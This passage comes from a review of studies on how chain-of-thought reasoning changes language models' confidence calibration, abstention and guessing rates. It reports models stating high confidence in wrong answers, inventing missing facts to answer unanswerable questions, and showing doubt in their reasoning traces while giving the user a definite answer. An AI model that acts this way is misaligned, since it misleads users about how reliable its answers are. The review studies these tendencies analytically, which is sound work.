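In another version, models stated a bare probability, such as 0.95, instead of choosing from ten labeled bins. Much of the reasoning models' advantage in ECE then disappeared. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill had an ECE of 0.184 and the ordinary Qwen model 0.195. On NonambigQA, three of the four reasoning models tested this way had a higher ECE than their counterparts. All four still had a higher AUROC on both sets, so their confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, even when it was just as inflated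 overall.

Mei and colleagues asked their models to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100. If the format affected their models as it did Yoon's, this would partly explain why one paper describes reasoning models as fairly well calibrated and the other describes them as badly overconfident.

### Cutting the chain short and taking it apart

Yoon and colleagues also stopped each chain of thought at every 10% of its length, from 0% to 100%, and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each point. They did this on the two factual sets, where accuracy hardly changes as the chain gets longer. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily, and nearly all the trends were statistically significant. For the ordinary models, Brier scores on NonambigQA were best before any reasoning and worse by the end of the chain.

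To find which part of the chain was responsible, they then removed one thing at a time from R1-Distill's chains and asked the model again for its answer and confidence.

| Chain given to the model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without reasoning about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
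| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No chain | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

The first and last rows compare the same model on the same TriviaQA questions with and without its reasoning. The chain raised accuracy from 69.7% to 72.7%. Without the chain, the ECE was 0.150, so average confidence was about 85% if the miscalibration was all overconfidence. The gap between average confidence and accuracy is never larger than the ECE, so average confidence with the chain was at most 77%. The chain therefore probably lowered confidence by about 8 points, rather than inflating it, while accuracy rose by 3 points.

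Removing the alternatives and backtracking had the largest effect. When R1-Distill was given chains that GPT-4.1 had cut down to the parts directly supporting the final answer, its ECE was about as high as with no chain at all. This fits the human experiments on one-sided reasons, although in Koriat's experiment a single supporting reason made no difference.

The pruning removed more than alternatives, though. In one of the paper's examples, the question is which country awards the Order of the Elephant. The original chain runs to five paragraphs, covers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway as alternatives, and includes several caveats that the answer isn't 100% certain. The pruned version is a few unhedged sentences about Denmark. Removing hedges alone had already raised ECE to 0.109. So the experiment shows that a short, one-sided, unhedged argument leaves this model overconfident, but not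 how much each of those features contributes.

Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident, but its stated confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, the model then almost always stated either 95% or 65% confidence, and it was generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%.

Ordinary models can pick up the exploratory style from a few examples. When Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's chains in the prompt, all three ordinary models they tested became better calibrated on both factual datasets. The largest change was in GLM-4, whose ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126. But making reasoning models continue past their natural stopping point, by adding "Wait," to the end of the chain, did not clearly improve their calibration.

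### A short chain compared with none

The ordinary models' poor results along the chain fit the findings of a study that made models reason before answering. *Multiple Choice Questions* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2025) tested seven non-reasoning models on MMLU, a set of more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In one condition, the model gave only the letter of its answer. In the other, it had to reason in at least three steps before giving the letter. The researchers measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to that letter.

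Accuracy rose with reasoning, and average confidence rose in all seven models. Confidence rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) increased in five models, most of all in the two small Llama models, where it rose from 0.11 to 0.28 and 0.29. It fell in the two strongest models, from 0.21 to 0.18 for GPT-4o-mini and from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o, presumably because their accuracy rose more than their confidence.

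Fu and colleagues then looked only at the questions on which a model chose the same option with and without reasoning. Accuracy on those questions is identical, so reasoning can't justify any extra confidence. Yet ECE rose in all seven models. It rose by 0.15 for the Llama models and only 0.02 for GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 2. This is good evidence that reasoning inflates confidence, though only slightly in some models.

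The inflated measure here is token probability, which after a chain of thought partly reflects how predictable the answer is from the text before it. In the prompt's example, the reasoning arrives at an average speed of 72 km/h for a car, then gives the letter next to "72 km/h". The probability is still somewhat informative. Fu and colleagues show a case where the model gave a wrong letter a probability of 94% after a coherent but mistaken argument, compared with more than 99% after correct reasoning. A jump in token probability isn't the same as a model stating that it is surer, but the stated confidence of Yoon's ordinary models, which doesn't depend on predicting a letter, also became less accurate by the end of the chain.

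Confidence rose in nearly every subject, and it rose most in scientific ones, where reasoning also tended to improve accuracy. In subjects such as history and moral disputes, reasoning made little difference to accuracy and often reduced it, but confidence in wrong answers rose considerably.

### More effort from the same model

Mei and colleagues studied four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, but no ordinary models. Their finding that reasoning models often state more than 85% confidence in wrong answers doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, because reasoning models can be overconfident and still be less overconfident than ordinary ones.

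For two of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, the researchers could set the amount of reasoning. Averaged over five sets of questions, more effort brought higher accuracy and better calibration, which is easy to miss behind the paper's headline conclusion. The sets differed a lot:

- On GPQA, which consists of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%.
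- On StrategyQA, where the models already did fairly well, neither changed much.
- On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, accuracy rose a little and ECE rose by much more.

If the GPQA figures are percentage points and the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence rose by about 5 points while accuracy rose by almost 11, so the added confidence was more than justified. On SimpleQA, confidence rose by more than accuracy, so the extra reasoning did inflate it. The models got fewer than 40% of those questions right, and longer reasoning can't do much for a model that never learned the fact.

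Mei and colleagues also pooled all five sets. As effort increased, more answers had a stated confidence between 85% and 100%, and answers in the 90–95% range became less accurate. High stated confidence at high effort therefore calls for some caution, even though the average calibration error fell.

The paper's most striking result is about questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. On these, o3-mini's ECE rose by 7 points from low to high effort and Claude's by 2. But accuracy on these questions is zero by definition, so the formula reduces to

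ECE = Σ (|B| / n) × |0 − conf(B)| = average confidence

o3-mini therefore became 7 points more confident in answers that stayed wrong. This result can't show whether the model's calibration got worse overall, because it excludes every question the model ever got right, including those it got right only with extra effort.

A model's ECE can rise on the questions it always gets wrong even as its overall overconfidence falls. Suppose a model answers 100 questions at low effort, gets 50 right, and states 70% confidence every time, so it is overconfident by 20 points. At high effort it gets 70 right, with an average confidence of 85% on those and 77% on the 30 it still gets wrong. Its ECE on those 30 has risen from 0.70 to 0.77, but its average confidence over all 100 questions is now 82.6%, so its overconfidence has shrunk to 12.6 points. Its confidence also now discriminates somewhat between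 right and wrong answers, which it didn't at low effort.

### A second pass over the trace

Mei and colleagues also had a model review its own reasoning. They gave a fresh copy of the model the question and the first copy's reasoning and answer, then asked how confident it was that the answer was right. It wasn't allowed to offer a different answer. They used three versions of the prompt. In the neutral version, they asked the model to think about the reasoning. In the second, they asked it to identify the flaws, and in the third they did the same but withheld the first copy's stated confidence.

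The neutral prompt slightly raised expected calibration error (ECE) on average and moved some answers from low confidence to high. The third prompt, which asked for flaws, lowered ECE on average, most of all on SimpleQA, but slightly raised it on the easier StrategyQA. Lord, Lepper and Preston found a similar pattern in people in their capital punishment experiment, where a specific instruction to consider the opposite result helped and a general request to be fair did not.

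The effect also differed between models, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet became worse, especially on StrategyQA and SimpleQA. The share of Claude's answers with a confidence between 90% and 95% nearly doubled. Claude started out the best calibrated, so it had less overconfidence to correct, but that doesn't explain why reviewing its own reasoning made it more confident. Mei and colleagues could only suggest that something in the closed model's design was responsible.

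Some of the models also weren't reviewing real traces, because their makers withhold them. The researchers had to tell these models to include their reasoning in the response, and text written for that purpose is closer to an explanation than to a trace.

### Guessing how sure the experts are

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) is another paper that people might cite against long reasoning, but it measures how well models guess experts' confidence, not how accurate the models' own confidence is. The experts who write the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) label many statements with how confident they are, from "low" to "very high". The researchers removed the labels from 300 of these statements and had models guess them. They then converted the labels to numbers from 0 to 3 and compared the average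 guess with the average true label.

Gemini 2.5 Flash overstated the experts' confidence by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. For judgments by the International Agency for Research on Cancer about whether various substances and exposures cause cancer, the overstatement also rose, from 15.6% with no reasoning to 35.6% with a budget of 320 tokens.

This experiment tests whether reasoning makes the model rate scientific claims as better established than they are. The figures don't show that the model became overconfident in its own answers, because nobody asked it how sure it was of them. It might guess "very high" for a statement and give that guess only a 40% chance of being correct. The effect could matter to someone who asks a chatbot how solid a finding is, but it isn't calibration as the other studies measure it.

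The budgets are also small. A budget of 384 tokens is about 300 words, and the maximum is 24,576 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements was 41.7% with no reasoning, peaked at 45.0% with budgets between 64 and 192 tokens, fell to 35.7% at 768, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that larger budgets consistently impair calibration, which is a strong claim to base on one model with such uneven results. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, overstated the experts' confidence by only 0.07 on the 0–3 scale, compared with 0.28 for GPT-4o.

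Lacombe and colleagues recommend search instead of longer reasoning, because Gemini 2.5 Pro got 89.3% of the labels right with web search and 48.7% without it. But the dataset's statements come from public IPCC reports, where the label appears in parentheses at the end of the original sentence, so a search for a statement could easily return its label. The paper doesn't describe blocking those reports from the results. The 89.3% may well measure how often the model found the label, and it is weak evidence that web sources help a model judge an uncertain claim.

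### Questions with no good answer

All of these experiments gave models questions that have answers, but a model can also show too much confidence by answering a question it should have declined or queried. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets that include such questions. Some rest on a false premise, some have no known answer, and some leave out a necessary fact. One example asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, but omits the dog's weight.

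The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstained by saying that it didn't know, pointing out the problem or adding a caveat. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average. They did worse even on mathematics problems with a missing condition, where they often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

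The researchers also varied s1.1's reasoning budget by cutting off its chain of thought at limits from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Accuracy on answerable questions rose with the budget, but abstention on unanswerable ones stayed flat in one dataset of word problems and fell in another. DeepSeek R1 Distill followed the same trend, while results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

This result seems to conflict with Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning made a closely related DeepSeek distillation less overconfident, but the two groups measured doubt differently. Yoon and colleagues asked for a confidence rating every time. Kirichenko and colleagues checked whether the final answer expressed doubt unprompted, and found that doubt often appeared only in the reasoning trace. When they gave the traces to the AI judge that scored the responses, it found more expressions of uncertainty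 that were still followed by a definite answer. The judge also counted more responses to answerable questions as abstentions, since a model like s1.1 writes "Wait" and criticizes itself whether or not anything is wrong.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to abstain. So reasoning may well make a model's internal uncertainty more accurate without the answer reflecting it. Someone who reads only the final answer, as most users do, would then see more confidence than the model's reasoning supports.

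A system prompt describing when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models, so part of the problem is that models default to answering. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the cause is training that rewards only correct answers.

### How often current models guess

The models in these studies are old by the standards of late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by an independent benchmarking firm, covers current ones. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, it has 3,000 factual questions with open answers. Models can decline to answer, and the firm defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

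wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. "Guessing rate" is a better name for it, because a model can have a high rate and still make few mistakes.

In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" effort setting had the highest accuracy so far, 57%, and a guessing rate of 86%. It therefore answered 37% of all the questions wrong, and refused or partially answered only 6%. The guessing rate was 36% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 50% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

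Guessing rates still varied widely in the fall. In *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), Artificial Analysis reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026), it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. These models all reason before answering, so reasoning alone doesn't determine how often a model guesses.

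The effect of more effort on a single model is harder to measure, but the current results for Claude Fable 5.2 allow a rough calculation. Artificial Analysis reports the model's accuracy and a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Effort setting | Right | Net score | Wrong | Guessing rate |
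|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 64 | 13% | about 57% |
| Xhigh | 78% | 65 | 13% | about 59% |
| Max | 79% | 67 | 12% | about 57% |

Rounding could move each of these guessing rates by about six points, so they are indistinguishable. More effort produced slightly more correct answers and no visible change in the tendency to guess. On the version of the test in use in September, Artificial Analysis gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 at xhigh, which also suggests that raising effort changes little at the top of the range.

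Gemini 4 Carbon may be different, guessing more often at higher effort. Its guessing rate is 4% at medium effort on the current page, while the rate reported in October for high effort was 11%. Artificial Analysis revised the test that month, so the two figures might cover different questions. But the third-lowest rate on the current page is 8%, so if the page includes Carbon at high effort, its rate there must be at least 8%. An increase with effort would fit the Mylopoulos case, in which a small OpenAI model declined at low effort and guessed at high effort.

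A guessing rate doesn't measure calibration, because it doesn't include how sure the model was. Fable 5.2 at maximum effort gives a full answer to about 91% of the questions and is right on 87% of those, whereas GPT-5.5, on an older version of the test, was right on about 61% of the questions it answered. A model that knows little can also keep its guessing rate low by declining often. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current page.

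The table lists what each study compared.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Reasoning models and ordinary models, both reasoning step by step | Stated confidence in ten bins; ECE, Brier, AUROC | Reasoning models better in 33 of 36 settings by the paper's count; much of the ECE advantage gone when models state a bare number |
| Yoon and colleagues | One reasoning model with its full chain, parts of it, or none | Same | ECE and AUROC better with the full chain than with none; a one-sided chain gives about the same ECE as none; removing hedges worsens ECE but improves AUROC |
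| Fu and colleagues | Seven ordinary models with and without a short chain | Token probability; ECE, Brier | Confidence up in all seven, more so on wrong answers; ECE worse in five, better in two |
| Mei and colleagues | Two reasoning models at low, medium and high effort | Stated confidence, 0–100; ECE | Better on average and on GPQA, worse on SimpleQA; surer of persistent errors |
| Mei and colleagues | Confidence before and after a second pass over the reasoning | Same | Asking for flaws helped DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini; Claude 3.7 Sonnet got worse |
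| Lacombe and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash at different reasoning budgets | Guesses of experts' confidence labels | Overstatement up from 6% to 21.3% at 384 tokens; the model's confidence in its own guesses not measured |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | Two reasoning models and the ordinary models beneath them; different budgets | Share of unanswerable questions on which the model holds back | 24% less abstention on average; flat or falling as the budget grows, with mixed results for o1 |
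| Artificial Analysis | Current models, some at several effort settings | Wrong answers as a share of all answers that aren't right | From 4% to about 59%; no visible change for Claude Fable 5.2 from high to max effort |

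## What in the reasoning moves the model's confidence?

Reasoning lowered R1-Distill's stated confidence on trivia questions, but it raised o3-mini's confidence in answers that stayed wrong. Researchers have three main explanations for the increases. The model may settle on an answer early and use the rest of the chain only to justify it. Its stated confidence may depend more on how committed it is to its answer than on how likely the answer is to be right. Particular words in the chain may also raise confidence, regardless of how good the argument is.

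### Settling on an answer early

Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, give the simplest version of the first explanation, which they call the hypothesis lock-in model. It has three steps:

1. Given a question q, the model draws a first hypothesis, h₀.
2. It generates the reasoning one token at a time. Each token depends on the question, on h₀ and on the reasoning so far, so tokens that support h₀ are more likely than tokens that contradict it.
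3. It gives an answer and a confidence, with the whole chain as input.

They assume that confidence rises with the chain's consistency, meaning the share of its tokens that support the model's first hypothesis, h₀. That share tends to grow as supporting text accumulates, so longer reasoning never lowers expected confidence. But whether the answer is right depends only on h₀, which the model drew before it began reasoning. If first hypotheses are right 60% of the time, accuracy stays at 60% however long the model reasons, while its confidence might climb from 70% to 95%.

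This assumes away the main benefit of reasoning, which is that it can change the answer. Hiremath and Hiremath accept that real models sometimes revise their first hypothesis, and their own data don't support the lock-in model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B 47 trick questions, such as whether all C are A if all A are B and all B are C. They used four instructions, which ranged from asking for a direct answer to asking for several approaches with checking. The average confidence in this table is the reported accuracy plus the reported overconfidence.

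| Reasoning | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) | Average confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 49.3 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 24.9 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 33.6 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 24.5 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

Overconfidence halved between no reasoning and heavy reasoning, because accuracy rose by 28 points and confidence by only 3. If the model locked in its first hypothesis, overconfidence should have grown with the reasoning budget. The paper defines its effect as an expected calibration error (ECE) that falls and then rises as the budget grows, but the reported ECE rose and then fell from 0.104 to 0.050 to 0.015.

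Those ECE figures can't be right. ECE can't be smaller than overall overconfidence, so the figure for heavy reasoning should be at least 0.245. The researchers could score only 42% of the responses because the rest lacked a readable answer or confidence level. The lock-in model is a useful statement of the idea, but this experiment provides almost no evidence for it.

Better evidence comes from checking the model's answer partway through its reasoning. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio and colleagues, 2026) estimated each answer's probability after every step. Models typically made some short-lived guesses and then jumped, often in a single step, to a stable answer with high probability. The jump often came well before the end of the chain, and stopping there shortened chains by up to 55% with little effect on performance.

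So many chains do have a long final stretch that no longer affects the answer. But this isn't quite lock-in. The models typically dropped their early guesses instead of defending them, and the steps after the jump left the answer's probability unchanged, when lock-in would have them push it up. (A probability that is already close to 1 can't rise much, of course.)

The jump in confidence may just reflect how predictable the answer becomes once the chain has reached a conclusion, which *The Cost of Reasoning* calls implicit answer conditioning. In one example, a vision-language model converges on 3 inches when the correct measurement is 2, and the probability of "3" rises sharply as it does. Across the models tested, reasoning usually improved accuracy but made token probabilities worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Longer traces had lower confidence on average, so length did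 not cause the jump.

### Does early commitment go with bad reasoning?

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, tested whether chains of thought that settle on an answer early are also worse arguments. They cut each chain at every 10% of its length and made the model answer immediately, several times at each point. They measured confidence as the share of these forced answers that matched the model's final answer. If nine out of ten match at the 20% mark, confidence there is 90%, whether or not the final answer is right. This measure differs from both stated confidence and token probability.

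They called a chain's confidence "progressive" if this share rose steadily along the chain (a rank correlation with position of at least 0.4) and "premature" if it didn't. Another model, o3-mini, then checked every chain for flaws, such as misreading the question or drawing a conclusion that contradicts the argument. The chains came from two 32-billion-parameter models, one ordinary and one trained to reason.

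| Questions | Flaws per premature chain | Flaws per progressive chain |
|---|---|---|
| CSQA (common sense) | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 5.84 | 4.36 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 2.78 | 2.50 |
| MuSR (long puzzles and mysteries) | 1.14 | 1.05 |

The paper says that premature confidence "strongly predicts" flawed reasoning, which is a fair description of the CSQA result but not of GPQA or MuSR. The CSQA result also holds among correct answers, so it isn't only due to wrong answers having worse arguments. With a slightly stricter cutoff, 12.5% of the premature chains that reached a correct answer had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the progressive ones.

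The count of flaws depends on the AI checker, and the paper's main example of a flaw doesn't look like one. In the example, James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and the question asks which idea he might *not* like. The model reasons that James would likely favor the option "control model", then answers "manual". Gai and colleagues present this answer as contradicting the model's reasoning. But if James would favor the control model, that is a reason not to pick it. Conclusions that contradict the argument were the most common type of flaw in the study, so mistakes like this could affect the count.

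The label "premature" is also imprecise. Agreement can fail to climb because it was high from the start or because it stayed low and erratic until the end. A model that can answer correctly without the reasoning will also settle on its answer early, which isn't a fault. So premature confidence is a warning sign about the reasoning, but the study didn't test whether it makes a model overconfident.

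*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures a model's uncertainty after each step of its reasoning. Its results support the idea that how uncertainty changes across the steps is more informative about accuracy than its final level. Keeping only the chains in which uncertainty fell consistently, about 74% of them, raised accuracy by 5.8 points. Selecting chains by low uncertainty at the last step raised it by only 2.2 points.

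### Training a model not to settle early

Gai and colleagues also used their measure as a training signal. They started from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which a model writes several answers to a question and each answer gets a score, its advantage, based on how its reward compares with the group's average. Training makes answers with a high advantage more likely. The researchers cut each chain at six points, from 0% to 100% of its length, and had the model answer ten times at each. This time they recorded the share c of answers that were *correct*, and subtracted this penalty from the advantage:

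penalty = η × (0.5c₁ + 0.3c₂ + 0.1c₃ − 0.1c₄ − 0.3c₅ − 0.5c₆)

Here η sets the strength of the penalty. With η = 1, if the share of correct answers climbs evenly from 0 to 1, the penalty is −0.70, which is a bonus of 0.70. If the forced answers are correct throughout, the terms cancel and the penalty is zero. The formula rewards a chain for becoming correct late rather than early, although the paper describes this as rewarding gradual growth. A chain that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through gets a bonus of 0.90, more than the gradual one.

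The largest gain was on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. On a hard version, a model with 3 billion parameters got 19.1% right after ordinary GRPO and 61.1% after GRPO with the penalty, while the share of flawed chains fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On an easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%. It rose 3 to 6 points on science questions and about 3 points on hard mathematics problems.

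The signal for Countdown uses correct answers, so it gives partial credit to chains that were right at some point and then ended wrong. That credit could improve accuracy even if settling early did no harm. Gai and colleagues tested for this by applying the penalty only to chains with a correct final answer. Accuracy still rose by 24 points, compared with 42 for the full method, so discouraging early answers does seem to help by itself.

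They measured success by accuracy, flaws and whether models admitted to using a misleading hint, which models did somewhat more often after the training. None of these measures calibration, so the training may have improved the models' reasoning without making their stated confidence more accurate.

Early commitment may also be more common in larger models. Among three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones had more premature chains even before any reinforcement learning. But all three are much smaller than current frontier models, so this trend may not continue.

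### Reading the answer off the activations

Other researchers look for early commitment inside the model. They train a probe, a small classifier that predicts something about the model's behavior from its internal activations. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports that on MMLU, probes could identify the final answer well before the text gave any sign of it. How early they could do this depended on how hard the task was for the model.

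Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied a different kind of decision, whether to call an external tool. Their probe could sometimes predict the decision before the model generated any reasoning. When they changed the activations to push the model towards the opposite decision, it switched in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. When it switched, the chain of thought often argued for the new decision. This looks a lot like psychology experiments in which people explained an outcome that the researcher had supplied, but the study didn't measure the model's confidence.

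But a successful probe doesn't show that the model has already chosen its final answer. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar test on a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. A quarter of the way through the chain, the probe identified the final answer 29.4% of the time, hardly better than the 26.7% from always guessing the most common letter. By the end it reached 91.5%. The probe was mostly detecting what the model was about to write. Just before a chain first mentioned an option the model would later reject, the probe picked that option 79% of the time and the final answer only 30%.

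*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction in experiments on arithmetic. When the researchers forced models to answer partway through the chain of thought, the answers usually became reliably correct only near the end. Some models therefore commit early to an answer on some questions, particularly easy ones, but not on all.

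### Readiness to stand by the answer

When a model says it is 90% sure, people usually take this as an estimate of the chance that it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested whether this number is better understood as a sign of whether the model will stand by its answer.

The experiment has two stages. First, the model answers a question and then, in a separate request, rates its confidence on a ten-point labeled scale much like Yoon and colleagues'. Neither request mentions abstaining. In the second stage, the model sees the question and its answer again and decides whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. Kumaran then calculates how well the first-stage confidence predicts each of two things, using AUROC for both:

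gap = AUROC for abstaining − AUROC for being correct

If confidence separates kept answers from withheld ones with an AUROC of 0.75, and right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.60, the gap is +0.15.

Kumaran tested four models without reasoning on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The gap for labeled confidence was positive in all eight combinations, from +0.05 to +0.26. For token probability, the gap ranged from −0.06 to +0.14 and was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight. Token probability also predicted correctness better, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for labeled confidence.

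A positive gap doesn't prove much by itself. Suppose a model's stated confidence were just a rough estimate of its chance of being right, and it abstained whenever that estimate was below 60%. Confidence would then predict abstaining perfectly but correctness only roughly. Kumaran tries to solve this problem by removing the part of stated confidence that token probability can account for. The remainder still predicted abstaining in all eight combinations (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49).

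Kumaran concludes that stated confidence contains a separate component related to commitment. Kumaran assumes that if stated confidence were just a noisy estimate of correctness, the leftover noise wouldn't predict abstaining. But if the model abstains when its confidence is low, any error in its confidence also affects whether it abstains. A model that consistently misjudges its own accuracy, and acts on the misjudgment, could therefore produce most of the same results. The experiment shows that a large part of stated confidence has little to do with correctness but still correlates with what the model does. It is less clear whether that part is "readiness to commit" or "a stable mistake", though the distinction makes little difference to a user who relies on the number.

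Kumaran repeated the test with four reasoning models on four sets of questions, including very hard ones. The models' reasoning traces were in context when they rated their confidence and decided whether to abstain. The gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median of +0.16, which isn't significantly different from the +0.13 for models without reasoning. So a chain of thought doesn't seem to create or close the gap. Token probability is a weaker benchmark for reasoning models, because it is often close to 1 by the end of a long chain regardless.

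Kumaran also looked for the decision to abstain inside Gemma 4, a Google model, run without reasoning. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before any prompt had mentioned abstaining, predicted whether the model would later abstain (AUROC 0.94). A similar probe for whether the answer was correct had an AUROC of only 0.66.

To test for cause and effect, Kumaran used steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations while it runs. The pattern was the average difference in activations between answers with high and low stated confidence, minus the part it shared with the equivalent pattern for token probability. Steering towards low confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model already rarely abstained. This is decent evidence that something related to stated confidence influences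 whether the model abstains. The test measured only abstaining, so it doesn't show that being committed to an answer raises stated confidence.

Models may also stick with an answer just because they gave it. In an experiment in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), models tended to keep their first answer when they could see it. This tendency disappeared when the researchers told them the answer came from another model. They then switched answers 33% of the time with the answer visible and 31% with it hidden.

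### Particular words

In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) looked for phrases that go with high or low confidence. They collected reasoning from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions, added "So, the answer is" to the end of each chain, and recorded the probability of the option the model chose. They used regression to estimate how this probability varied with the one- to five-word phrases in the chain.

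In a small DeepSeek model, the phrases "options hmm" and "answer wait let" were associated with higher confidence, although a person who says "hmm" or "wait" usually sounds less sure. "Perhaps" and "really stuck" were associated with lower confidence, as one would expect. But many other phrases on the low-confidence list, such as "km upstream", "pythagorean theorem" and "selling price", come from mathematics problems. Their link to low confidence probably reflects which questions were hard for the model more than any effect of the phrases themselves.

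Ozaki and colleagues also told each model, in one condition, to avoid the five phrases most associated with high confidence and, in another, to use them. If the phrases raise confidence, avoiding them should reduce overconfidence and using them should increase it.

| Model | ECE: normal | ECE: avoiding phrases | ECE: using phrases | Accuracy: normal | Accuracy: avoiding | Accuracy: using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
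| R1 Qwen | 0.334 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 62.7% | 63.0% | 61.6% |
| R1 Qwen3 | 0.198 | 0.166 | 0.167 | 75.9% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| Nemotron | 0.415 | 0.334 | 0.409 | 51.0% | 55.3% | 49.6% |
| Phi-4 | 0.199 | 0.194 | 0.209 | 79.5% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| GPT-oss | 0.191 | 0.191 | 0.197 | 78.3% | 79.5% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.329 | 0.205 | 0.245 | 27.4% | 50.1% | 29.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.132 | 66.0% | 65.4% | 24.5% |

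Avoiding the phrases lowered ECE in six of the seven models, but using them also lowered it in five. If the phrases caused overconfidence, using them should have raised ECE. The paper nevertheless says that using them made the models more overconfident.

Accuracy also changed a lot, which makes ECE a poor measure of how confidence changed. If R1 Qwen3 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence rose from about 96% to 99% when it avoided the phrases, and its ECE fell only because its accuracy rose by more. Phi-4 mini's accuracy fell to chance when it had to use the phrases, so that instruction seems to have broken its reasoning altogether.

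The instruction to avoid the phrases also included a warning that they lead to overconfidence. When the researchers left out the warning, most of the improvement disappeared in Nemotron (ECE was 0.404 instead of 0.334), and about two-thirds disappeared in Qwen2.5. The mention of overconfidence may itself have changed how those models answered.

Ozaki and colleagues make a better case that length doesn't explain the results. Longer reasoning had little consistent relationship with confidence across models, even though both instructions changed the length of the chains considerably. But they also report that chains of similar length had nearly the same average confidence whether the model was told to avoid the phrases, told to use them or given neither instruction. If length doesn't affect confidence, and chains of the same length have nearly the same confidence under all three conditions,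 then the phrases can't have changed average confidence much either.

The most direct evidence that wording matters comes from a test in which the researchers made the phrases less likely during generation, rather than relying on instructions. This reduced ECE in several models and left accuracy mostly unchanged. Banning the phrases worked less well and sometimes hurt accuracy badly. Wording may therefore affect confidence, but the experiments don't establish how large the effect is or which phrases are responsible.

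### Is any of this about fluency?

Most of these mechanisms would work just as well with clumsy reasoning. A model can settle on an answer early and then defend it badly, and a rambling chain can make its answer as predictable as a polished one does. Kumaran's results don't depend on how well the reasoning reads, since half the models tested wrote no reasoning. Kumaran suggests models might use something like fluency as a cue when rating their confidence, much as people do, but leaves this for future work.

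The phrases that Ozaki and colleagues linked to confidence are stylistic, but they aren't fluent. Besides "hmm" and "wait", several models' confidence was associated with repetitions such as "options option" and "step step", which a reader would find awkward and which add nothing to the argument.

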